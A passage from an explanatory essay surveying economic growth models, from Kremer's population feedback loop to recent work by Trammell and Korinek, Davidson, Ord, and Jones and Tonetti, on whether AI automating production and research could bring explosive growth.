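| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | no boomerangs, spear-throwers or tools with handles |

The Tasmanians even lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of nearby Flinders Island, which is much smaller, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

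If land area made no difference, the four regions in the table would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ending up in this order. This is modest evidence that land area mattered, and large landmasses have other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's model also predicted only about a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas. Still, the ranking does not depend on guesses about ancient populations, and it is hard to explain if technology improves at the same pace everywhere.

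### The mathematics of acceleration

A single equation shows when such a loop leads to faster and faster growth:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here S is the size of the system, such as world population or output, and dS/dt is how fast it increases. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β). In the idea production function, β measured only how much harder it gets to find ideas. Here β is a net figure, because a larger S also means more people looking for ideas. If the extra people more than make up for the extra difficulty, β is negative and growth speeds up.

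Starting from S = 1, the solution is S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), or e^t when β is 0.

| Time | β = −0.5 | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.4 | 4 |

With β at −0.5, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. With β at 0, growth is exponential. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, and S has only quadrupled by the time it reaches infinity in the first column.

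Kremer's simple model assumes that ideas do not get harder to find, so its net β is −1. He shows that the loop can still speed up growth if they do. When land has an exponent of one third in the production formula, a doubling of technology eventually raises population eightfold. If β in the idea production function is 1, only twice as many researchers are needed after that doubling to keep technology growing at the same rate, so growth still accelerates.

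But if that β is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the modern United States, it takes 8.6 times as many researchers, and the acceleration disappears. Garfinkel makes this objection in general terms in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when more recent data are used.

Whether growth accelerates depends heavily on the importance of land. If land's exponent is 0.54, the estimate for England before the Industrial Revolution, growth accelerates only if β is below about 1.9. With an exponent of 0.1, which Kremer also considers, β only has to be below 10. Nobody knows whether the modern estimate of β applies to ancient farmers.

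### How richer families broke the loop

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 historical population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the population scientist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was von Foerster's birthday, chosen as a joke, and the estimate had a margin of five and a half years either way. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the curve had world population doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

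World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s.

A fuller version of Kremer's model predicts this change. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough to outpace it, income per person rises. As incomes rise from a low level, parents at first have more surviving children, but later they have fewer, because schooling matters more and time spent raising children costs more in lost wages. This shift to smaller families, called the demographic transition, ends the acceleration without famine or overcrowding.

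After the transition, higher output still pays for schools and laboratories, but it no longer produces more people to work in them. If ideas are also getting harder to find, growth should stop accelerating. Tom Davidson likewise argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that models with diminishing returns to research are consistent with growth's failure to speed up since 1880.

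Theories that tie growth to population have more trouble explaining why growth has not slowed down. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. On Jones's account, this steadiness is partly a coincidence, because rising research and education offset the slower population growth.

### Roodman's curve and Hanson's eras

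Population stopped being a good measure of the whole system once people began to get richer instead of more numerous. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) therefore uses world output. Its model adds random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so an epidemic in one century can delay growth in the next.

Using estimates going back to 10,000 BC, Roodman puts β at −0.55, close to the −0.5 in the example. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite at a median date of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. He does not expect this to happen, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. He thinks it could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, a simulated economy that had been heading for infinite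 output fell to zero instead.

The economist Robin Hanson models the same history as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate. These are the estimates from his preferred version of the model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998).

| Era | Time for world output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
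| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson argues this is because the shift from farming to industry is gradual and was still under way when he wrote.

His curve misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for a simple hyperbolic curve, although it has more parameters to adjust. Unlike Roodman's curve, it never reaches infinity, but if the next era speeds up growth by as much as the last two did, the economy will double about every two weeks.

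### How much can the ancient data show?

Both forecasts rely on numbers that are partly guesses. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's appendix shows that his main source puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while another puts it at 86.5 million.

Population estimates differ in their trends as well as their totals. In Kremer's main series, population grew by about 0.04 percent a year between the years 1 and 1000. In a series by the demographer John Durand, it rose only from 300 to 310 million, or about 0.003 percent a year. On Durand's figures, growth in that millennium was slower than the average over the previous ten thousand years.

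Roodman tested how much such errors matter by raising or lowering the older output figures by as much as their estimated uncertainty, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. The choice of what to measure matters far more. The same model gives 2175 when fitted to population alone, and it fits income per person so badly that the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

Garfinkel concludes that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. In the discussion under his essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but argued that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with a few eras of constant growth fits this period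 badly.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because countries industrialised at different times. Trammell and Korinek point out that this made the acceleration in world income per person look gradual. World growth can rise for decades as more countries adopt existing methods, even if growth in the leading economies is not speeding up.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman says growth may well have sped up in separate episodes, possibly all in the past. He also argues that Garfinkel tested too narrow a claim, because any negative β eventually leads to infinity, even if the growth rate is not exactly proportional to the size of the economy, as it is in Kremer's simple model.

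Recent decades are a better test because the data are good, and neither forecast does well. Roodman's model underestimates output during the Industrial Revolution and has increasingly overestimated it since 1960. A smooth curve with β at −0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that the world economy would grow by almost 9 percent a year in 2026, about three times the actual rate. Hanson's preferred curve implies growth of about 5 percent a year between 2000 and 2020, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000, which is about 3.7 percent a year.

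Hanson's forecast of the next era also rests on the only two changes between economic eras in his data. If the industrial era had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

### From more people to more machines

The case for faster growth from AI depends not on either date but on whether acceleration stopped because higher output no longer led to more people. The number of machines still rises with output, so if computers could do research, the loop would run again.

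Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that semi-endogenous theory fits both the early acceleration and the later steady growth. They regard this as moderately strong evidence that AI workers able to replace people would make growth accelerate again. They also give some weight to accounts in which institutions matter more than the number of workers, in which case adding researchers might achieve much less.

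If Garfinkel is right that growth jumped only once, there is no long-standing trend for AI to restore. That removes one reason to expect acceleration, but not the argument from the idea production function, which relies on how research works today rather than on estimates of ancient populations. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* takes a middle position, calling the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with the feedback loop.

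Even perfect records of ancient output could not settle the matter because, like the studies of modern researchers, they would cover only periods when people did the research. They could not show whether research by computers would run short of something else, such as laboratories or energy, or how fast the new loop would run. A child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, while people can copy software in minutes once they have built the computers to run it.

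## What do growth models predict if AI replaces workers and researchers?

AI could create a new feedback loop between output and research, whose speed would depend on which jobs machines take over and how much the machines cost. In the simplest models, machines do all the work of producing goods and services, and technology does not improve. In more complex models, machines also do research, and predictions range from slightly faster growth to a singularity.

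### Machines do all the production

If robots can run the sewing machines in the tailors' workshop, returns to capital no longer diminish, and growth settles at a constant rate:

Growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

The depreciation rate is the share of machines that wear out each year. Trammell and Korinek derive the same result but ignore depreciation. Suppose people save 25 percent of output and the depreciation rate is 5 percent.

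| Yearly output from $1 of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| $0.50 | 7.5% | 10 years |
| $1.00 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| $1.40 | 30% | 2.6 years |

Full automation of production could therefore bring either ordinary or explosive growth without any new inventions. Machines take three years to produce goods worth as much as themselves in the first row, and one year in the third row.

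The cost of building a machine that can do a worker's job is a better guide to an economy run by machines than today's ratio of output to capital. The United States produced about $29 trillion in 2024 with a capital stock of very roughly $70 trillion, a ratio of about 0.4, but people did much of the work behind that output.

Erdil and Besiroglu work this out for an economy that can invest in AI workers as well as ordinary capital, with no improvement in technology. They calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of an AI worker is below this limit:

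$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If people save 20 percent of output, the limit is about $15,000, which is also their rough estimate of the cost of computing power equal to a human brain's, about 10^15 operations per second. At the same saving rate, growth would be only about 6 percent if an AI worker cost $150,000. They also find that delays of a few years between investing and having the new AI workers would lower growth only slightly.

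The $15,000 cost of an AI worker is the weak point of this estimate, because nobody knows how much computing an AI would need to do an average job. The figure covers computing and electricity but not a robot body, which an AI replacing a plumber would need. But the cost of a given AI ability has been falling. A review by Eth and Davidson, cited by Trammell and Korinek, estimates that the computing needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, halving the cost of an AI worker raises the growth rate by about 60 percent, for example from 6 to nearly 10 percent a year.

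If robots that can do everything a worker does are possible, rising wages should eventually make them worth building as an economy grows richer, even if they stay expensive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with capital's exponent at one third, firms start building robots once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, American workers have about $420,000 of capital each, so such a robot would be worth building at any price below about $850,000.

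### What people would earn and buy

The labour share would fall towards zero in most of these models, but wages might not. If output rose tenfold while the labour share fell from 60 to 6 percent, workers would earn the same total as before. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain, although those in the most exposed jobs may lose. Wages could still fall for all workers if robots became so productive that investors stopped paying for the equipment people work with.

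If machines build all the machines but people are still needed to make consumer goods, capital can grow much faster than consumption. For example, if capital grows by 20 percent a year and has an exponent of one third in the production of consumer goods, consumption grows by about 6.7 percent a year and the labour share stays constant. This combination depends on a special assumption about how easily machines replace people, so Trammell and Korinek set it aside as unlikely.

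### Better machines and limited land

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. Either the growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date, or output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in hyperbolic growth.

If production is fully automated and people keep improving the machines, growth speeds up over time. Suppose $1 of capital produces $1 of output a year, a quarter of output is invested, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and technology improves by 2 percent a year. The economy then grows at about 22 percent a year at first. After 35 years, each dollar of capital produces $2 of output a year, and growth has risen to about 47 percent.

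Land and other natural resources weaken this result because people cannot make more of them. Their owners receive less than 5 percent of income today, so Trammell and Korinek give land an exponent of 0.05 in the production formula, which leaves 0.95 for machines. Land is now the fixed input, as the ten tailors were, so diminishing returns come back, but very weakly. With no new technology, capital's growth rate would fall from 20 percent to about 13 percent by the time capital had grown a thousandfold.

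If technology improves at a steady rate, growth settles at:

Long-run growth = TFP growth ÷ land's share of income

If AI replaced workers and land's share were 5 percent, TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year would support growth of 26 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in an economy where capital's exponent is one third. If land's share were 10 percent, growth would be 13 percent.

This formula assumes that more machines can always make up for scarce land. If they cannot, landowners will receive a rising share of income, and output will eventually grow only as fast as people learn to get more out of each acre or unit of energy. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this to limit growth in the foreseeable future, partly because sunlight brings the Earth more than 5,000 times as much energy as people use. But if energy use grew by 20 percent a year, it would equal all that sunlight in 47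 years.

### Machines do the research

If computers can do research but production still needs people, capital replaces human researchers in the idea production function. Higher output then funds more research.

Whether growth accelerates depends on β and λ, the exponent that allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If capital grows in step with technology, as it does here with a constant population, then:

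Growth rate of technology ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with the level of technology, A, only if λ is greater than β. Aghion and colleagues show that fully automated research produces a singularity when λ is 1 and β is below 1. With Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide β of 3.1, the model no longer produces one. Doubling technology provides twice as many computers for research, but maintaining the same growth rate requires 8.6 times as many.

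In their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that automating research alone may not transform growth. If λ is a third of β and the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

It could take a long time to get there, though, and growth could be fast in the meantime. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. Trammell and Korinek take the number of chips from Epoch AI, which estimates that the chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, capacity would grow 64-fold in five years. If total research effort rose 64-fold and stayed there, productivity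 would end up about 3.8 times as high as it would otherwise have been, even with β at 3.1. Spread over 30 years, that would add about 4.5 percentage points a year to growth.

Machines might also be better suited to research than the historical estimates imply. A laboratory can copy its best AI researcher, whereas a growing profession may have to recruit less talented people. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that correcting for this raises the ratio of λ to β from about one third to three fifths. Large AI systems might also combine more ideas at once than a person can, and share results faster than people can talk. These advantages could make growth faster, but the corrected ratio is still below 1, the value at which growth would start to accelerate.

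AI could also raise growth less than expected, because much useful knowledge comes from making and using things. If AI researchers need that knowledge, even a million of them may have to wait for factories and customers to produce it. Research would then speed up only as fast as the rest of the economy.

### Models in which more research does not help

Everything so far assumes that more research effort speeds up growth, at least for a while. This assumption doesn't hold in some fully endogenous models. In one version, growth has an upper limit because experiments must be done one after another, and adding researchers only brings growth closer to that limit. The US data fit this explanation too, since λ and β could both be close to zero. Growth did not speed up as US research effort multiplied, so any such limit is probably close to today's rate. Automating research would then do little to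 raise growth, unless machines could also shorten the experiments.

Creative destruction could also limit growth. If AI lets rivals overtake a market leader within weeks, firms have less reason to pay for research. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which people still have to do part of the research, and AI slows or even ends growth by making it too easy for firms to take each other's customers. Governments could get around this problem by paying for research themselves, but that would not remove a limit set by how long experiments take.

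### Machines do both

When machines take over production as well as research, the feedback loops in production and research strengthen each other. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, and these raise output again even without further advances in technology. If capital's exponent in the production function is α, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1 ÷ (1−α) percent. That is 1.5 percent when α is one third and 10 percent when α is 0.9.

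Growth is hyperbolic in Trammell and Korinek's version of the model if:

ξ ÷ (1−α) > β

Here ξ is the exponent on capital in research. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, we can read ξ as the share of research tasks that machines do, and α as the share of production tasks they do.

| Share of research done by machines | Share of production needed if β is 1 | Share of production needed if β is 3.1 |
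|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 100% | any | 68% |

Growth can therefore become hyperbolic while people still do much of the work, as Aghion and colleagues emphasise. The bottom right figure matches a calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu. Machines already account for about a third of production in this sense, so to reach 68 percent they would have to take over about half of what people do now.

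If machines did all the production, even a little automated research would be enough for a singularity, whatever β is. If production also needs land, with a 5 percent share, and β is 3.1, machines would have to do about 16 percent of research. This is why growth models so often predict an explosion from AI that can do everything people do. The high estimate of β prevents a singularity when machines do only research, but it matters much less when they also do all the production.

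The results in the table depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being 1. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and Aghion and colleagues find that growth does not explode unless machines can do all of them.

### Adding up the feedback

A single β for all research hides large differences between fields. For example, β is much lower for computer chips, which AI runs on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in the others. In the paper, "explosive" growth means any growth that is faster than exponential.

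The amount of work AI can do depends on spending on chips, on how much computing each dollar buys and on how efficiently software uses it. Suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent. It comes back as further AI labour in four ways:

| Where AI works | What happens | Further AI labour, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Production | output rises, which pays for more chips | fY |
| Software research | each chip does more useful work | fS ÷ βS |
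| Chip research | each dollar buys more computing | fH ÷ βH |
| All other research | productivity rises, then output, which pays for more chips | fA ÷ ((1−α) × βA) |

Each f is the share of the work in that area that AI does, and each β applies to research in that area. The labour share is 1−α. Davidson and colleagues call the effects of software and chip research the technological feedback loop. The economic feedback loop consists of the two effects that work through higher output and spending. Growth accelerates if the four numbers add up to more than 1:

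fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

If the sum is above 1, an extra 1 percent of AI labour eventually leads to more than another 1 percent, which leads to more again. If the sum is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the process fades.

If βS is 1, βH is 0.2, βA is 3.1 and the labour share is 0.6, then AI doing all the work everywhere would add 1 to the sum from production, 1 from software research, 5 from chip research and about 0.54 from other research, for a total of 7.54. For growth to accelerate, AI therefore has to do 1 ÷ 7.54, or about 13 percent, of the work in every area. The share rises to 17 percent if AI works only in software and chip research, and to 20 percent if it works only in chip research.

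These thresholds are very low, mainly because of chips. Trammell and Korinek warn that the estimate for chips assumes the industry did not benefit from advances made elsewhere. If it did, and the true βH was therefore 0.4, the threshold for chip research alone would double to 40 percent, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 to about 20 percent.

The shares weight tasks by their importance to the result, so a laboratory where AI writes most of the code has not necessarily automated most of its research. If the sum is only slightly above the threshold of 1, growth accelerates very slowly at first.

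### A singularity in six years?

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

With the values above, the sum in this case is about 1.33, of which software research contributes 1.00, chip research 0.25, production 0.05 and other research 0.03. The result therefore depends heavily on βS. If βS were above about 1.5, the sum would fall below 1, and the same amount of automation would never produce a singularity.

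Nobody has measured βS well. Eth and Davidson's evidence suggests a value below 1, because the efficiency of AI software has roughly doubled each year while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. But researchers also use computers for experiments. If research effort, counting both researchers and computing, tripled each year, a doubling of efficiency would imply a βS of about 1.6, which is too high for the singularity. Trammell and Korinek likewise note that the estimate does not account for other inputs or for advances in other fields.

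The simulation also leaves out weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. With AI doing 5 percent of production tasks, the simple formula implies that a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises output by about 41 percent, and a millionfold increase doubles it. If the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions, no amount of AI labour could raise output by more than about 5 percent, which is the gain from moving people to the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that their result still holds with weak links if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The forecast therefore depends on rapid automation well beyond software research, and the six-year figure is not a prediction of when that automation will happen.

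Epoch AI's GATE is a 2025 model of AI automation and the economy by Erdil and colleagues. Trammell and Korinek group it with models in which AI automates nearly all research within several years and rapid growth follows, though they caution that some elements of these models are speculative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a set of scenarios published by Anthropic, compares GATE with the most extreme of its scenarios, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, a dramatic change but far from infinite output.

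### Software that improves itself

The fastest route in these models needs no new chips. If AI does all the research on AI software, better software lets existing chips supply more AI labour, which improves the software further. Software efficiency then grows hyperbolically if βS is below 1.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such models describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. They show how many AI researchers of a given ability a company could run, but not whether it could build a better one. AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, so Ord treats the efficiency model as a kind of lower bound. However, even unlimited computing power might not help much with work whose quality is hard to check automatically, because much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with checkable answers.

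Ord's main objection is that the equations assume every improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he proves that a singularity requires it to shrink rapidly towards zero.

Suppose each round of research doubles what an AI system can do. If the first round takes 12 months and every later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, and the system's ability becomes infinite. If no round can take less than a month, the first four rounds still take 22.5 months, but after that the system's ability doubles only once a month. At month 24 it can do 32 times as much as at the start, and a year later about 130,000 times as much.

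If each round of AI improvement takes some minimum time, a singularity is impossible, but progress can still be extremely fast. On the path Ord thinks most plausible, growth accelerates while AI shortens each round, continues at a high, constant rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and levels off as the systems approach some limit. He adds that AI progress could be dangerously fast even without accelerating, if automation made ten years of ordinary progress every year.

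His argument is especially a problem for the low thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Chip research contributes by far the most to the sum, but its rounds are among the slowest. Engineers can rewrite the instructions that guide an AI system in seconds and redesign its training in months, but replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these times, but chip research, which has the largest effect per round, would probably still be one of the last to speed up.

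The start of an explosion might also be hard to recognise. Trammell and Korinek note that if automated research drives the change, economic statistics may barely move until shortly before growth takes off, so today's ordinary growth rates cannot rule it out. Faster progress in AI would not prove that a singularity was coming either, because a measure of ability that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after could keep accelerating this way forever without reaching infinity. Ord suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report how long they take to develop each generation of AI, especially how long the main stages of training take.

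## Can the tasks AI does badly hold back the whole economy?

A model easily produces explosive growth if it assumes that plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Real production often allows less of this substitution. If sewing became free and unlimited, the tailors' workshop still couldn't sell more coats than it could cut, so cutting would be the weak link.

Kremer, the economist behind the population model, built a theory on this idea in 1993. He was inspired partly by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to the Conversable Economist. Record cold made the shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle enough to leak, and it exploded, which better engines or computers would not have prevented.

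### If half of all tasks became free

How much a weak link matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Output is then:

Output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ amount done, across all tasks)

In this example, output is 1 divided by the average of 1 ÷ amount across all tasks, where "amount" is how much of a task gets done. If people do one unit of every task, the average is 1 and output is 1. If AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, 1 ÷ amount falls to zero for those tasks, so the average falls to a half and output doubles. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the other half, the workforce can do two units of each remaining task. The average then falls to a quarter and output reaches 4, which is the limit however good AI becomes at its half of the tasks.

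Most of the gain comes long before AI's boost to productivity is unlimited. The next table shows what happens if AI makes each hour of work on half the tasks more productive and people divide their time between tasks in the best way.

| Productivity in half of the tasks | Total output | Share of spending on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 50% |
| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 24% |
| 100 times higher | 3.3 | 9% |
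| 10,000 times higher | 3.9 | 1% |
| unlimited | 4 | 0% |

The falling share of spending on tasks that get cheaper is part of Baumol's cost disease, named after the American economist William Baumol. People spend more of their income on the tasks that don't get cheaper, so growth comes to depend on those tasks, where productivity rises slowly.

Jones and Tonetti give the example of computers in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The share of US private business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Firms use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

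For any σ below 1, the most that the economy can produce, compared with output before automation, is:

Maximum output = (1 − automated share)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of human tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 316 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

At σ = 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and at σ = 1, output has no limit. Between the two, output has a limit as long as some tasks need people, but that limit can be very high. A hundredfold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 26 percent a year. Weak links therefore rule out a singularity if some tasks always need people, but they don't rule out decades of explosive growth.

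Some well-known estimates are much lower. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all the work of today's software with unlimited productivity, US GDP would rise by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. They estimate an 18 percent gain at σ = 0.3 if AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. According to the Conversable Economist, Charles Jones estimates in a later essay that replacing half of all inputs would give a 19 percent gain.

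These figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. In the cognitive example, a third of the economy's inputs would be free for other uses. If they were as productive in the remaining tasks as the people and machines already doing them, GDP would rise by nearly 80 percent instead of 18 percent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the 18 percent figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the first few decades.

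### How much growth has automation produced so far?

Jones and Tonetti mainly aim to measure past automation and use it to judge what AI might do. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines and people can each get better at their tasks, and TFP can also rise for other reasons, such as better products.

Switching a task from people to machines brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machines keep improving at the task while people mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

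To measure automation, the researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. For US private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

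They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex calculation, is often easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines.

When machines take over tasks, the same workers can concentrate on those that remain. With σ at 0.3, this alone would raise the effectiveness of labour by 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year. The measured increase was 2.3 percent, which leaves no growth to be explained by people getting better at individual tasks or by other sources of TFP growth. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

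Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on new tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42 percent, because ever cheaper machines would have been doing the same few tasks. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023, and farming would have lost 28 percent of its TFP growth since 1950. If automation had instead been frozen in 1987, the loss would have been 20 percent in the computer industry, 50 percent in retail and software, and 57 percent in car making.

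The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1, and exceeds 100 percent if σ is 0.5. More seriously, if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the machines' minimum lead over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly if the machines had had fewer uses. The general point that better machines raise growth mainly by spreading to new tasks is more convincing than the 87 percent figure.

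### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They keep σ at 0.3, set β at 3 and have the population grow by 1 percent a year. One simulation assumes that the pattern of US private business continues, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

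| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, per year | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | about 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Result by 2060 | income 13% above its old trend | infinite income, unless some tasks always need people |

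They run each simulation with three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3 percent, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve in the model. But if AI continues the past pattern, the three assumptions give paths that look the same for the next 75 years.

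Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year as the human share shrinks towards zero, though it takes far more than a century to get close. The rate is this high because the feedback loop has a strength of 0.95, just below the value of 1 at which growth would become hyperbolic. At a strength of 0.9, long-run growth would be only 9 percent. The historical data aren't precise enough to distinguish between these two strengths, so the model's slow start is a more reliable result than its long-run growth rate.

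The problem with the fast simulation is that it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it describes an economy in which machines everywhere are already improving like computers. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome in between.

The numbers have also changed between drafts, as Jones and Tonetti warned. The 87 percent figure and both simulations come from their March 2026 version. Their January draft reported that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all TFP growth, and that income in 2060 would be 19 percent above its old trend, but it had no computer-industry simulation. A summary of a February seminar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". By May, the slides for Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*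 (2026) showed growth reaching 13 percent in the computer-industry case, compared with a little under 10 percent in the March draft.

### Weak links in research

Automated research is supposed to drive much of the acceleration, but research also has weak links. Charles Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

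The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field, from cancer treatment to software design, depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. He calls what a field gains from more capable AI the "marginal returns to intelligence."

The earlier example shows how small those returns can be. Suppose AI does half of the research tasks in a field and σ is 0.5. If AI goes from being 100 times as productive as people at those tasks to 10,000 times, research output rises by only 19 percent. If AI's productivity at its half is already unlimited and it takes over another tenth of the tasks, the limit on research output rises by 56 percent. A smarter AI would probably both improve at its current tasks and take over new ones, but a higher test score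 is little guide to how fast a field will move if AI hasn't taken over any new tasks.

Falling returns to research reduce the effect further. If AI did 80 percent of all research tasks with unlimited productivity, research effort could rise at most 25-fold. With β at 3.1, a permanent 25-fold increase would eventually make productivity about 2.8 times as high as it would otherwise have been, which would be a large but one-time gain.

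### Can computing power replace researchers?

Research on AI itself is the most important case for a rapid takeoff. It uses chips mainly to run AI systems that can take over researchers' work and to run experiments that test ideas. The supply of chips for experiments may be a weak link that holds back human and AI researchers alike.

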